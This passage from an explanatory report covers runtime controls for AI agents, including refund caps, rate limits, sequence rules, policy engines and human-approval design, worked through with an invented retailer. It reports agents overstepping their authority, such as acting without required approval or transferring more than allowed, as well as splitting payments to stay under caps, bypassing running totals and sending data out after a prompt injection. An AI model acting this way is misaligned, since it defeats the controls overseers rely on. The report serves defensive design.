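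IMDA advises companies to consider fixed, system-level controls instead of instructions, especially for higher-risk actions. If an agent has to follow a set procedure, for instance, the company should build the sequence into the software. But IMDA accepts that a model can be the most effective safeguard when fixed rules cannot easily define the risk. It gives the example of harmful content, which can take too many forms for a list of forbidden words to cover.

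HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a newer type of AgentCore rule that can send free text to a separate service, which checks its meaning for inappropriate content. The retailer could use such a check on the messages its agent sends to customers, since a limit on amounts would not block an insulting message.

A model that judges requests needs time and money for each decision, whereas a fixed rule needs almost none once someone has written it. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a system in which a model reads the whole conversation before each change, their simulations took 74% longer on average. The judging model may also give two similar customers different answers, and a customer can try to manipulate it just as she can the agent.

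The retailer can reduce these problems by giving the model a smaller question. *From Alignment to Access Control* describes systems that split a complex instruction into small parts and closely check the model's work on each one. For a goodwill payment, the order database can show how late the parcel was and whether the customer has already received compensation. The model then only has to judge how serious the consequences were. *ToolGuardian* reports encouraging results from a model that received standardised facts, explicit guidance and a fixed format for its answers. Here, the format might allow only "minor", "serious" or "unclear", and staff would handle the unclear cases.

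Fixed rules should still limit what the model's judgement can cost. As an illustration, the retailer could cap each goodwill payment at $20 and require both the policy engine and the judging model to agree:

payment allowed = (rules allow it) ∧ (model finds it justified)

Under this arrangement, the model can refuse a payment that the rules permit, but it cannot approve one that they forbid. A customer who invents a funeral might get $20 that she doesn't deserve, but not $400. But she could try again with another order. Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so the retailer would need to keep a separate running total to stop her.

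## Limiting totals, rates and sequences of actions

An agent can stay within its limit on every call and still spend far too much in total. If the retailer's agent paid one $100 refund a second, it would pay out $8.64 million in a day (86,400 seconds × $100) without exceeding its limit. Cedar cannot prevent this because it evaluates each request separately. The retailer needs path-dependent rules, which allow or block an action based on what the agent, or other agents, did earlier.

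Agents can cause such losses without an attacker. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes an agent that places a series of orders, each below the approval threshold, and another that retries a failing tool all night until it uses up its budget.

### Caps for the refund agent

The retailer can combine several limits, each of which stops a different kind of loss. All figures are illustrative.

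| Limit on the agent | What it stops |
|---|---|
| $100 per refund | A single large payment |
| 3 refunds a minute | A fast loop |
| $45,000 a day | A long run of small payments |
| $200 per customer in 30 days | A large claim that someone splits into small ones |
| No more than the customer paid for the order | Repeated refunds on one order |

The agent's small refunds normally total $36,000 a day, and the daily cap of $45,000 is 25% above that. At one $100 refund a second, the agent would reach the cap in seven and a half minutes. A rate limit of three refunds a minute would extend that to two and a half hours, which gives staff a chance to notice. The rate limit would be far too weak on its own, since it would allow $432,000 in refunds a day.

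The refund service can add the daily and customer caps to the condition it already checks for each order. Let *D* be what the agent has paid out today and *C* what it has paid this customer in the last 30 days. The agent may pay an amount *a* only if:

0 < *a* ≤ min($100, amount paid − amount already refunded, $45,000 − *D*, $200 − *C*)

Suppose a customer has a $450 claim on one order, which would normally need a person's approval. She, or an agent that is trying to be helpful, splits it into five payments of $90:

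| Payment | Customer's 30-day total if the agent pays | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| First $90 | $90 | Pay |
| Second $90 | $180 | Pay |
| Third $90 | $270 | Refuse |

The fourth and fifth payments fail for the same reason, and the remaining $270 of the claim is referred to staff. But the customer has already received $180 of a claim that a person should have seen first. The retailer could close most of this gap by applying the $100 limit to the agent's total payments on an order, so the second $90 payment would also fail.

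A written cap also has to define its period. If the daily total resets at midnight and there is no rate limit, a runaway agent could pay $45,000 just before midnight and $45,000 just after, or $90,000 in 15 minutes. A window that always covers the previous 24 hours prevents this. A limit of "no more than three transfers per hour" is similarly ambiguous, because it could mean three by one caller or three for one account, according to the AWS article republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub.

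### Keeping the running total

The total has to be stored where the model cannot change it. The retailer's refund service can keep it in a database and update it with every payment. If the agent kept the total in its own notes, a customer's message could cause the model to treat the total as zero, and a restart could erase the notes.

#### Two refunds at the same moment

Even a correct total can fail when requests arrive together. Suppose a customer has already received $90 and sends two more $90 claims from two browser windows:

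| Step | Claim A | Claim B | Customer's actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The service reads the total, $90 | | $90 |
| 2 | | The service reads the total, $90 | $90 |
| 3 | $180 is within the cap, so the service pays | | $180 |
| 4 | | $180 is within the cap, so the service pays | $270 |

Each check was correct when the service made it, but the customer ends up $70 over the cap. With five windows and no earlier refunds, she could collect the whole $450.

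The service can prevent this by reserving the amount before it pays. In simplified form, it sends the database this command:

```
update customer_totals
set committed = committed + 90
where customer = 789
  and committed + 90 <= 200
```

The `committed` column includes both completed payments and reservations. The database compares and adds the amounts in one indivisible step, so claim B fails because $180 is already committed. To enforce a real 30-day cap, the service has to add up dated entries and lock the customer's record while it does so. It should also reserve the amount against the daily cap and the order in the same transaction, so that either all the reservations succeed or none does.

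If the payment goes through, the reservation becomes part of the permanent total. If the payment system rejects it, the service releases the reserved amount. If no answer arrives, the service should keep the reservation until it finds out what happened, since the customer may already have the money.

Amazon's newer rule language, Dogwood, offers a similar choice. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes three $2,000 transfers that arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, so it denies the third.

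Counting requests is safer, but the total can include money that was never paid. If the retailer's agent has paid a customer $90 twice and a third $90 request was refused, it should still be able to refund that customer $20. But if the refused request counts, the total is already $270 and the $20 refund fails too. AWS's accounts differ on whether refused requests count. They do according to the article that HKU SPACE AI Hub republished, but AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* says that request events cover authorised requests and that denials are recorded separately as errors. A company should test such a rule with a refused request before relying on it.

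#### The same refund twice

Suppose the payment system refunds $40, but the connection drops before the agent receives confirmation. The agent treats the payment as failed and tries again, which would give the customer $80 in total. The cap on each order stops the second refund if the order cost $40. But if the customer paid $90 and was due $40 for one damaged item, both refunds fit within every limit.

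The usual way to prevent duplicate payments is an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended payment, such as "order-123-item-2-damage". The payment system stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the system returns the stored result without paying again. It should reject a request that reuses the key with a different amount.

Ordinary software should create the key from the details of the case. The model might generate a new key for each attempt, and the payment system would then treat every retry as a new refund. The key also has to distinguish between items, or a customer with two damaged items in one order would get only one refund.

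#### Limiting speed and consumption

Rate limits can also control costs other than refunds. Each step an agent takes uses tokens, the small pieces of text for which model suppliers charge. AWS's *Rate limit metrics* gives an example that allows each caller 300 requests and 50,000 tokens a minute. A company can also limit how many requests are in progress at once, which catches an agent that holds connections open without sending much.

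Token limits have the same weakness as a total that counts only completed payments. The gateway estimates the length of the input beforehand but can measure the length of the answer only afterwards, so a caller can temporarily exceed the limit. Exceeding a token limit slightly hardly matters, but the retailer should not wait until refunds are paid to count them.

Limiting the number of steps in one task is also useful. If a refund usually takes six tool calls, an agent that has made 30 is probably stuck, and its software can stop it and pass the case to staff.

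### Rules about the order of actions

Some harmful sequences of actions involve no amounts. An agent may need to read patients' records and to send messages to outside services, but it should not send those messages after reading a record. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* gives the example of a healthcare agent that is allowed to send an outside notification at the start of a session. Once the agent has read a patient's chart, the gateway refuses every outside call until the session ends. A prompt injection in the chart could still cause the model to try to send the data, but the gateway would block the message.

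Instructions are as unreliable for controlling the sequence of actions as they are for limiting amounts. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* describes a traveller asking a support agent to change a $1,450 hotel booking. Company policy required a manager's approval first, but the agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, made the change without it in 15 of 20 attempts. This was one task and one mid-sized model, so the failure rate is weak evidence about other agents.

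The retailer cannot copy the healthcare rule exactly, because its agent almost always reads an order and then writes to the customer. It could instead allow messages only to the customer whose order the agent has read. The rule has to cover every way the agent can send information outside the company, including attachments and support-ticket comments that outsiders can read, because an agent that cannot send an email may try another tool.

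Sequence rules can also require an earlier action. In an AWS example, an agent may transfer money only to an account it has looked up in the past hour. The retailer could allow refunds only on orders the agent has looked up during the conversation, which would stop a refund on an order number the model had made up. The refund service would still have to check that the order belongs to the customer.

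Rules about the order of actions must distinguish an attempt from a result. AWS describes an agent that may install new software only after it has run the tests. The stated aim is that the tests must pass, but the example rule checks only that the agent ran them, so the agent could install the software even if the tests failed. The rule should also require the test tool's output to show that the tests passed.

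### A general framework for rules on paths

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, March 2026) proposes a general way to describe all these rules. It starts from the execution path, the sequence of steps an agent takes on a task. Each step has a type, an input and an output, and may be a call to a language model, a call to a tool or a delegation to another agent.

Before each new step, a policy function evaluates it against rule *j*:

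πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The function has four inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's identity and registered details | The refund agent, which the head of customer service owns |
| Pᵢ | The path so far | Read the complaint, looked up order 123, paid $90 |
| s\* | The proposed next step | Pay another $90 on order 123 |
| Σ | Facts that all agents share | All copies of the agent have paid $44,300 today |

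A policy function returns a number between 0 and 1, which Kaptein and colleagues interpret as the probability that the step would break the rule. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision. Ordinary access control is a simple case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. An instruction to the model isn't a policy function, because it doesn't evaluate anything.

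The policy engine can keep a short summary of the agent's path, such as the number of steps so far and the most sensitive data the agent has read. It can update this summary as the agent works, so it does not need to reread the whole path at every step.

#### The combined score

The engine combines the results for all the rules into one violation score:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If one rule gives 0.1 and another gives 0.2, the score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Kaptein and colleagues describe this as the probability that the step breaks at least one rule, which is true only if the violations are independent. The probability would be 0.2 if the step could break the 0.1 rule only when it also broke the other, and 0.3 if it could never break both. Violations of the retailer's limits would probably overlap, since a customer who splits a claim approaches several caps at once.

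The score also rises with the number of rules. Fifty rules that each give 0.02 combine to about 0.64, so the engine might block a step that no single rule would block. The paper lists this among its open problems.

Depending on the score, the engine lets the step through, pauses it (for example, to ask a person) or blocks it and ends the task. A company chooses the thresholds to get as much useful work as possible within a risk budget *B*:

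maximise expected usefulness, subject to expected violations ≤ *B*

The engine estimates the number of violations by adding up the scores at the last step of each task. If each of the retailer's 1,000 daily refund tasks ended with a score of 0.001, the estimate would be one violation a day. A budget of 0.5 violations a day would then require stricter thresholds. The tasks do not have to be independent for this sum to be valid. The goal includes usefulness because an engine could otherwise meet any budget by blocking everything.

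#### How much of the framework is ready to use

The paper reports no experiment. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, which develops such a policy engine, so they have a commercial interest in the approach. Kyvvu's engine treats its scores as signs of severity because the company does not yet have enough data to turn them into probabilities. For example, one of the paper's rules scores an attempt to send data outside the organization by dividing the data's sensitivity level by the highest level. Level 3 out of 5 gives 0.6, but nobody has shown that 60% of such attempts are violations.

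The retailer's caps avoid this problem because they always give 0 or 1. The combined score is 1 if the refund breaks any cap and 0 otherwise, whether or not the violations are independent. The retailer can therefore take the path and the shared facts into account, which is the most practical part of the framework, without relying on the probabilities.

Kaptein and colleagues also assume that current agents don't plan their actions to stay below the thresholds. This seems optimistic for a limit as simple as $100. An agent that gets the reply "refused, over $100" might well try $90 several times, and it needs no long-term memory or hidden plan to do so.

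### Limits across several agents

The retailer's agents, like the sub-agents in a chain, all have to reserve money from the same totals. If ten copies of the refund agent each kept their own daily total, together they could pay $450,000. With separate totals, a customer could also collect $200 from the chat agent and another $200 from the agent that answers email.

Banks face a harder version of this problem with information barriers, which keep one department's confidential information from another. In Kaptein and colleagues' example, an advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to an agent on the trading side. Each agent has permission for its own part, but together they may carry information across the barrier. The policy engine can prevent this only if it records centrally that the advisory agent has read about the deal. When that agent tries to involve the trading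 side, the rule returns 1 and the engine blocks the step.

The record also has to cover work that agents delegate. If a sub-agent reads restricted data and returns a summary, its parent has received restricted information without opening the file. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that the parent should at least take on the highest sensitivity level and any barrier labels from the sub-agent's work. They leave open how much else to pass on.

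Shared records bring back the problem of simultaneous calls. Kyvvu's engine lets its copies of the shared record differ briefly, and the company acknowledges that the engine may miss violations when many agents act at once. That may be acceptable for a barrier that agents seldom approach, but a spending cap needs a record that all agents read and update in strict order, even if some must wait briefly.

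*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes keeping the history as a graph of events. A company writes its rules in Datalog, a language for logical rules, and software builds the graph and checks it before each action. A graph works better than a single list for several agents, because their actions branch and rejoin.

### Amazon's temporal policies

In the summer of 2026, Amazon added path-dependent rules to AgentCore under the name temporal policies. Developers write them in Dogwood, which accepts every existing Cedar rule and adds conditions on earlier events. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can require an earlier event within a time window, count events or add up amounts. In simplified form, with the sum in plain words, the retailer could limit what the agent pays in one conversation:

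```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == "pay_refund",
  resource == "refund-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  sum of cents requested within 24h > 20000
};
```

The sum includes the current request, so for three $90 refunds the engine would compare 9,000, 18,000 and 27,000 cents with the limit and deny the third. In an example from AWS, the rule applies once the total reaches $3,000, so two $1,000 transfers pass and the third fails.

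The engine keeps a separate history for each session, which is a group of requests with the same session ID. The calling software chooses the ID, and AWS recommends a new one for each conversation. On a gateway that requires login, two callers who send the same ID still have separate histories. The history can continue when a request passes from one agent to another, if the gateways and agents are in the same AWS account and region.

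These boundaries determine which of the retailer's limits the engine can enforce:

| Limit | Can a temporal policy enforce it? |
|---|---|
| $45,000 a day for all customers | No, because it does not add amounts across sessions |
| $200 per customer in 30 days | No, because it looks back at most 24 hours |
| No more than the customer paid for the order | Not reliably, because earlier refunds may be in other sessions |
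| $200 in one conversation | Yes |
| Refunds only on orders the agent has looked up in the conversation | Yes |

The retailer therefore still needs to keep totals in its refund service. Temporal policies are more useful for controlling the order of actions and for stopping a loop within one conversation. AWS warns that a limit on calls per session is not a security control against a determined caller, who can reset the count by starting a new session. The retailer's own software should create the session ID, so neither the agent nor the customer can change it.

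Adding or updating a temporal policy also resets the history, because AWS ends the open sessions and the new ones start empty. If the retailer cut the limit for a conversation from $200 to $50 during a wave of fraud, a customer who had already received $180 could receive another $50. This is another reason to keep the most important totals elsewhere.

Rules about history are also harder to check than ordinary Cedar rules. InfoQ reports that Amazon made Dogwood a separate language because Cedar's automated analysis does not work on temporal conditions. An example in AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows how easily errors get in. An agent that trades shares has a cap of $60,000 per session, but the rule for the cap adds up amounts from price lookups instead of trades.

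That cap is also flawed because it is a permit rule. The article has other permit rules for the same trading tool, including one that requires only a recent price lookup. Under Amazon's documented logic, one matching permit is enough if no forbid rule applies, so a trade could exceed the cap and still pass. A cap should be a forbid rule, as it is in Amazon's documentation. Another rule in the article is meant to withdraw the right to trade after 15 minutes without contact with a human adviser, but as written it permits trades only if the agent has had no such contact in the last 15 minutes.

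### Bypassed controls, missing records and busy days

A running total includes only the payments that are added to it. This is another reason for the payment system to accept requests only from the refund service. Otherwise, an agent that can run its own code might write a script that pays refunds without adding them to the total. The call centre's refunds must go through the same service.

Records can also be missing or wrong. If the database restarts with an empty table, every customer appears to have received nothing. A rule about restricted data has no effect on a file nobody has labelled as restricted. InfoQ's requirements for a reliable history include trustworthy timestamps, proof of where each event came from and durable storage. The history also needs a retention period, because tool calls can contain sensitive data. For its 30-day cap, the retailer needs only the customer, the date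 and the amount, and can delete each entry after 30 days.

Controls differ in what they do when information is missing. According to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*, Amazon's rate limits let requests through by default if the service that counts them is unavailable, and companies should not rely on them alone for security. Under Amazon's stricter temporal policies, a request without a session ID fails. If the retailer's refund service cannot read a total, it should pay nothing and pass the case to staff, as it would if the policy engine broke.

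Even when everything works, a cap can delay payments to honest customers. Suppose the retailer receives 1,500 small requests on the day after a holiday instead of the usual 900. At $40 each, they total $60,000, but the $45,000 cap covers only 1,125 of them. If the requests arrive evenly over 24 hours, the agent stops paying at six in the evening, and the last 375 customers must wait for staff. A fraudster could cause the same problem on purpose by collecting $200 through each of 225 accounts, which would exhaust the cap.

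Kaptein and colleagues leave open which tasks should stop when a risk budget runs out. For refunds, the default is first come, first served, which is simple but ignores how good each claim is. The retailer could set aside part of the cap for requests that need little judgement, such as returns the warehouse has already scanned. It could also raise the cap before a predictable rush, if the head of customer service approves.

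An early warning would help, but an alert at 80% of the cap would go off at $36,000, which the agent pays out on an ordinary day. Comparing the total with the usual amount for that hour would be more useful, because staff could find out by noon whether they were dealing with fraud or a busy day. The retailer should never reject a claim because the agent has reached its daily cap, since customers still have their legal rights to a refund.

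## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

Staff at the invented retailer must approve any refund between $100 and $500 before it is paid. Their time costs money and their attention is limited, so the retailer has to choose which requests are worth reviewing.

### Levels of human involvement

IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement, shown here with illustrative examples.

| Level | What the person does | Example at the retailer |
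|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every action | In the first week of a trial, staff approve all refunds |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over at any time | An employee and the agent work through a disputed claim together |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in after failures | Staff approve refunds between $100 and $500 |
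| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing but may audit the work afterwards | The agent pays $40, and an employee checks a sample the next day |

One agent can work at several levels, depending on the action. An audit comes too late to stop a payment, but it can reveal patterns and measure the error rate. The retailer needs to know that rate to decide where approval is worthwhile.

IMDA's usual triggers for approval are high stakes, irreversibility and unusual behaviour. High-stakes actions include editing sensitive data and anything that may create legal liability. Irreversible ones include permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments. IMDA's example of unusual behaviour is an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.

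Applied literally, the irreversibility trigger would require a person to approve every $40 refund and every message, so the retailer uses it only when the amount is large enough to matter. But unusual behaviour can justify requiring approval even for a small amount. For example, software could hold a $40 refund if the customer had already made four claims that month.

### Who decides when the agent must ask

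The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. A message that leads an agent to pay a false claim could also lead it to treat the claim as needing no review.

The agencies also recommend that agents stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain. The two recommendations are compatible if the agent can request extra reviews but never skip required ones. The refund agent may send a doubtful $40 request to staff, but it cannot decide a $200 request on its own, even if the answer seems obvious.

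Models often, but not always, follow a written approval rule. In one test in *DelegationBench* (2026), the model acted without a required approval in 2 of 600 cases. At that rate, 90 medium refunds a day would produce about two unapproved payments a week.

The models in *Bank-World* (2026), a set of simulated banking tasks, did worse. Gemini took twelve actions without prior approval, Opus eleven and Sol eight. In one task, Gemini transferred $51,800 when it had authority for only $43,650. The retailer's payment software checks every approval itself because of errors like these.

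### Where a review pays for itself

The retailer can estimate its approval threshold from four illustrative figures. A review takes three minutes, and a reviewer costs $30 an hour, so each review costs $1.50. The agent is wrong about 2% of refunds, and reviewers catch 80% of those errors. For a refund of *a* dollars, a review saves more than it costs if:

0.02 × 0.80 × *a* > $1.50

*a* > $1.50 ÷ 0.016 = $93.75

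This supports a threshold near $100, but the answer depends heavily on the two percentages:

| Agent's error rate | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 40% | Reviewers catch 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $187.50 | $375.00 | $750.00 |
| 2% | $93.75 | $187.50 | $375.00 |
| 4% | $46.88 | $93.75 | $187.50 |

If reviewers caught only one error in five, the retailer would lose money by reviewing a $200 refund at the 2% error rate. It should measure both the error rate and the share of errors reviewers catch before it treats $100 as more than a starting point.

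The formula also leaves out several things that could move the threshold:

| What the formula omits | Likely effect on the threshold |
|---|---|
| Customers wait hours for money they are owed | Higher |
| Reviewers reject some valid claims | Higher |
| Reviewers catch fewer errors as they tire | Higher |
| Dishonest customers learn to claim $99 | Lower, or random checks below it |
| A wrong decision may breach consumer law | Review some cases whatever the amount |

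Random checks are probably the best answer to the $99 claims. If staff reviewed 5% of small refunds before payment, they would do 45 extra reviews a day, costing $67.50. With an average refund of $40, these reviews would directly save $28.80. The other $38.70 would pay for an up-to-date estimate of the error rate and some deterrence.

#### The workload

A threshold also has to produce a number of reviews that staff can manage. Suppose the retailer became nervous and sent half of the small refunds to review as well:

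| What staff review | Reviews a day | Hours a day | Cost | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds between $100 and $500 | 90 | 4.5 | $135 | $288 |
| The same, plus half of the small refunds | 540 | 27 | $810 | $576 |

The extra 450 reviews would prevent another $288 of losses but cost $675. They would also turn a part-time task into more than three full-time jobs. The $288 estimate depends on reviewers still catching 80% of errors at six times the volume, which is doubtful.

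*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five actions a day for approval with one that sends five hundred. The second may not be safer despite the extra review, because by the three-hundredth routine request the reviewer may be approving everything. The paper supports this argument with modelling, not observations of reviewers.

An agent's accuracy alone does not show how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 1,000 requests a day, that difference would mean 96 more reviews daily, or almost five hours of staff time.

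### How often people approve, and what they miss

Most evidence on approvals comes from programmers, whose coding agents ask permission to run commands or change files. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do object when the decision is larger.

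Some users stop reviewing individual actions. New users of Claude Code have every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so practitioners may be less careful than these figures suggest.

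#### Experiments with known errors

Approval rates cannot show how many errors people miss. For that, researchers have to plant errors and count how many people catch.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

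Anthropic was making that check the default in its product when it published these results, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than an employee would. Still, if the retailer's reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, the break-even refund would be about $551, and no refund the agent may propose would be worth reviewing.

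In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. When they missed it, they rated their confidence in their work 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't.

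A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defect was in the next task, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer who has just caught an error may soon relax.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied everyday tasks, which are closer to the retailer's. In the study, 113 people in the United States without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. About a third of this group approved $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested.

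Some of those approvals may have been sensible. For example, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Approving an action outside the original request is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than approving a dangerous command.

Yan also let one group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. The group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Its members saw an average of 10.9 approval requests, compared with 18 for people who were asked about every action. Yet they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group. The two groups did not see exactly the same requests, but the result suggests that fewer interruptions may not be enough to make people careful.

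### What a useful request shows

An accurate approval request can still give the reviewer very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that uninformative requests were a factor in 31 of them. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much it helps to give reviewers better information. In the paper's main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows what is in the file.

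They recruited 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four designs:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action and its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
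| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it may have helped further, but the range of plausible effects includes zero. Reviewers with better information also rejected slightly more legitimate requests, which at the retailer would mean turning down customers who were owed money. The retailer can't use these rejection rates directly, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, while only about 2% of the retailer's requests are wrong.

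A clearer display can also make people too confident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave 12 people a new interface that listed a task's requirements and marked whether the agent had met them. Participants found errors faster than with the old interface, but their overall accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. The researchers suspect the green check marks contributed to this higher confidence.

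IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, perhaps with a confidence score. A score could have the same effect as the check marks, especially if the agent produces it. The retailer would do better to show facts from its own records:

| Line in the request | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|
| Pay $200 to the card used for order 321 | The exact payment that will go out |
| Customer paid $250; no earlier refund on this order | The payment record |
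| Two other refunds of $90 each in the past 30 days | The customer's running total |
| Customer reports a torn sleeve; photograph attached | The customer, with no independent check |
| Needs approval because it is over $100 | The rule that stopped the payment |

The third line matters because a $200 claim may look ordinary until the reviewer sees the earlier ones. The fourth separates what the customer says from what the retailer has confirmed.

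The reviewer also needs more choices than "yes" and "no". *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lets a reviewer approve a draft, reject it with a reason, edit it, abstain or pass it to someone else. Rejecting should take no more work than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when this took extra effort. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Requiring a written reason only for rejections could therefore push tired reviewers towards approval. IMDA suggests requiring a written reason for either decision when the risk is high.

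### Signs of careless approval

IMDA recommends tracking the override rate (how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals) and how quickly reviewers respond. A low override rate may mean reviewers are approving proposals automatically, and very fast responses may mean they are tired or trust the agent too much.

Neither measure proves carelessness. With a 2% error rate, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and makes no other mistakes rejects only 1.6% of requests. The chance that this reviewer approves 100 requests in a row is:

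0.984¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.20

So one careful reviewer in five would have the same record over 100 requests as someone who approved everything unread.

Data on real reviewers is just as hard to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people of code written by agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments as they gained experience. They may have become careless, but the agents may also have improved, and the researchers had no direct measure of the code's quality.

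The median response time in the same data rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. These times include waiting in the queue, because they were measured from when the agent submitted its code, so the increase may not reflect greater care. The retailer should instead measure from when an employee opens a request.

Planted errors are a more direct test. The retailer could add 20 false claims a month to the queue, with software that blocks payment if a reviewer approves one. If reviewers caught 16, that would give some support to the 80% in the threshold formula, although 20 cases give only a rough estimate. Staff should know that some requests are tests, but not which ones.

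The retailer can also compare approval rates at the start and end of a shift. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends watching for changes in acceptance as reviewers tire, and suggests rotating them between tasks. If the approval rate jumps after two hours, the retailer could split the 4.5 hours of daily reviewing among three people.

### Tencent's settings for a coding agent

CodeBuddy, a coding agent that engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent use, combines several of these ideas. In its account in IMDA's framework, Tencent describes these default settings:

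| Action | Approval | How long the approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Read files and list folders | Not needed | |
| Edit files | Needed | The current session |
| Run a command on the computer | Needed | Permanently, for that project or command |
| Fetch something from the network | Needed | Not stated |
| Use an external tool | Depends on "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules | Depends on the rules, with an extra check when someone connects a new tool server |

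Users or their organisation can change the defaults for each project. An internal documentation site may need few approvals, while a project with access to passwords or live systems should have more. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language. In Tencent's example, a long database command comes with a note that it will make a compressed backup and leave the original unchanged.

Most of this is sensible. Reading a file can expose a secret to the agent, but the agent then needs approval for a network request that could send the secret elsewhere. The explanation addresses opaque commands, as long as the exact command stays visible beside it. But if a model writes the explanation, an attacker who misleads the model could also make a harmful command sound safe.

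The permanent approvals are the weak point because commands can do much more damage than a single file edit, yet approval for them lasts longer. Anthropic found that 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created permanent rules for programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. Tencent partly deals with this by monitoring commands. If a developer has permanently allowed a command that fetches documentation, and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask again. This depends on the monitor detecting the change, and Tencent gives no figures on how often it does.

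The retailer could copy the different defaults for different actions, but not the long-lasting approvals. A programmer may reasonably allow an agent to edit files for an afternoon, but a refund approval covers only one payment.

### When nobody answers

IMDA recommends denying an action by default when no supervisor is reachable, or when the agent tries something new that the company's approval policies don't cover. At the retailer, a $200 request that arrives at three in the morning therefore stays unpaid until someone reviews it.

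The software should not treat an unanswered request as a refusal either. It could tell the customer that an employee will decide, and pass the request to a second reviewer after four working hours. If that person doesn't respond, it should alert the head of customer service.

Delays also create a backlog. If nobody reviews refunds at the weekend, staff arrive on Monday to 180 waiting requests and receive another 90 during the day. Those 270 reviews take 13.5 hours. One person would have to rush through them, so the retailer needs either two reviewers on Mondays or someone on duty at the weekend.

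### How much a company can rely on approval

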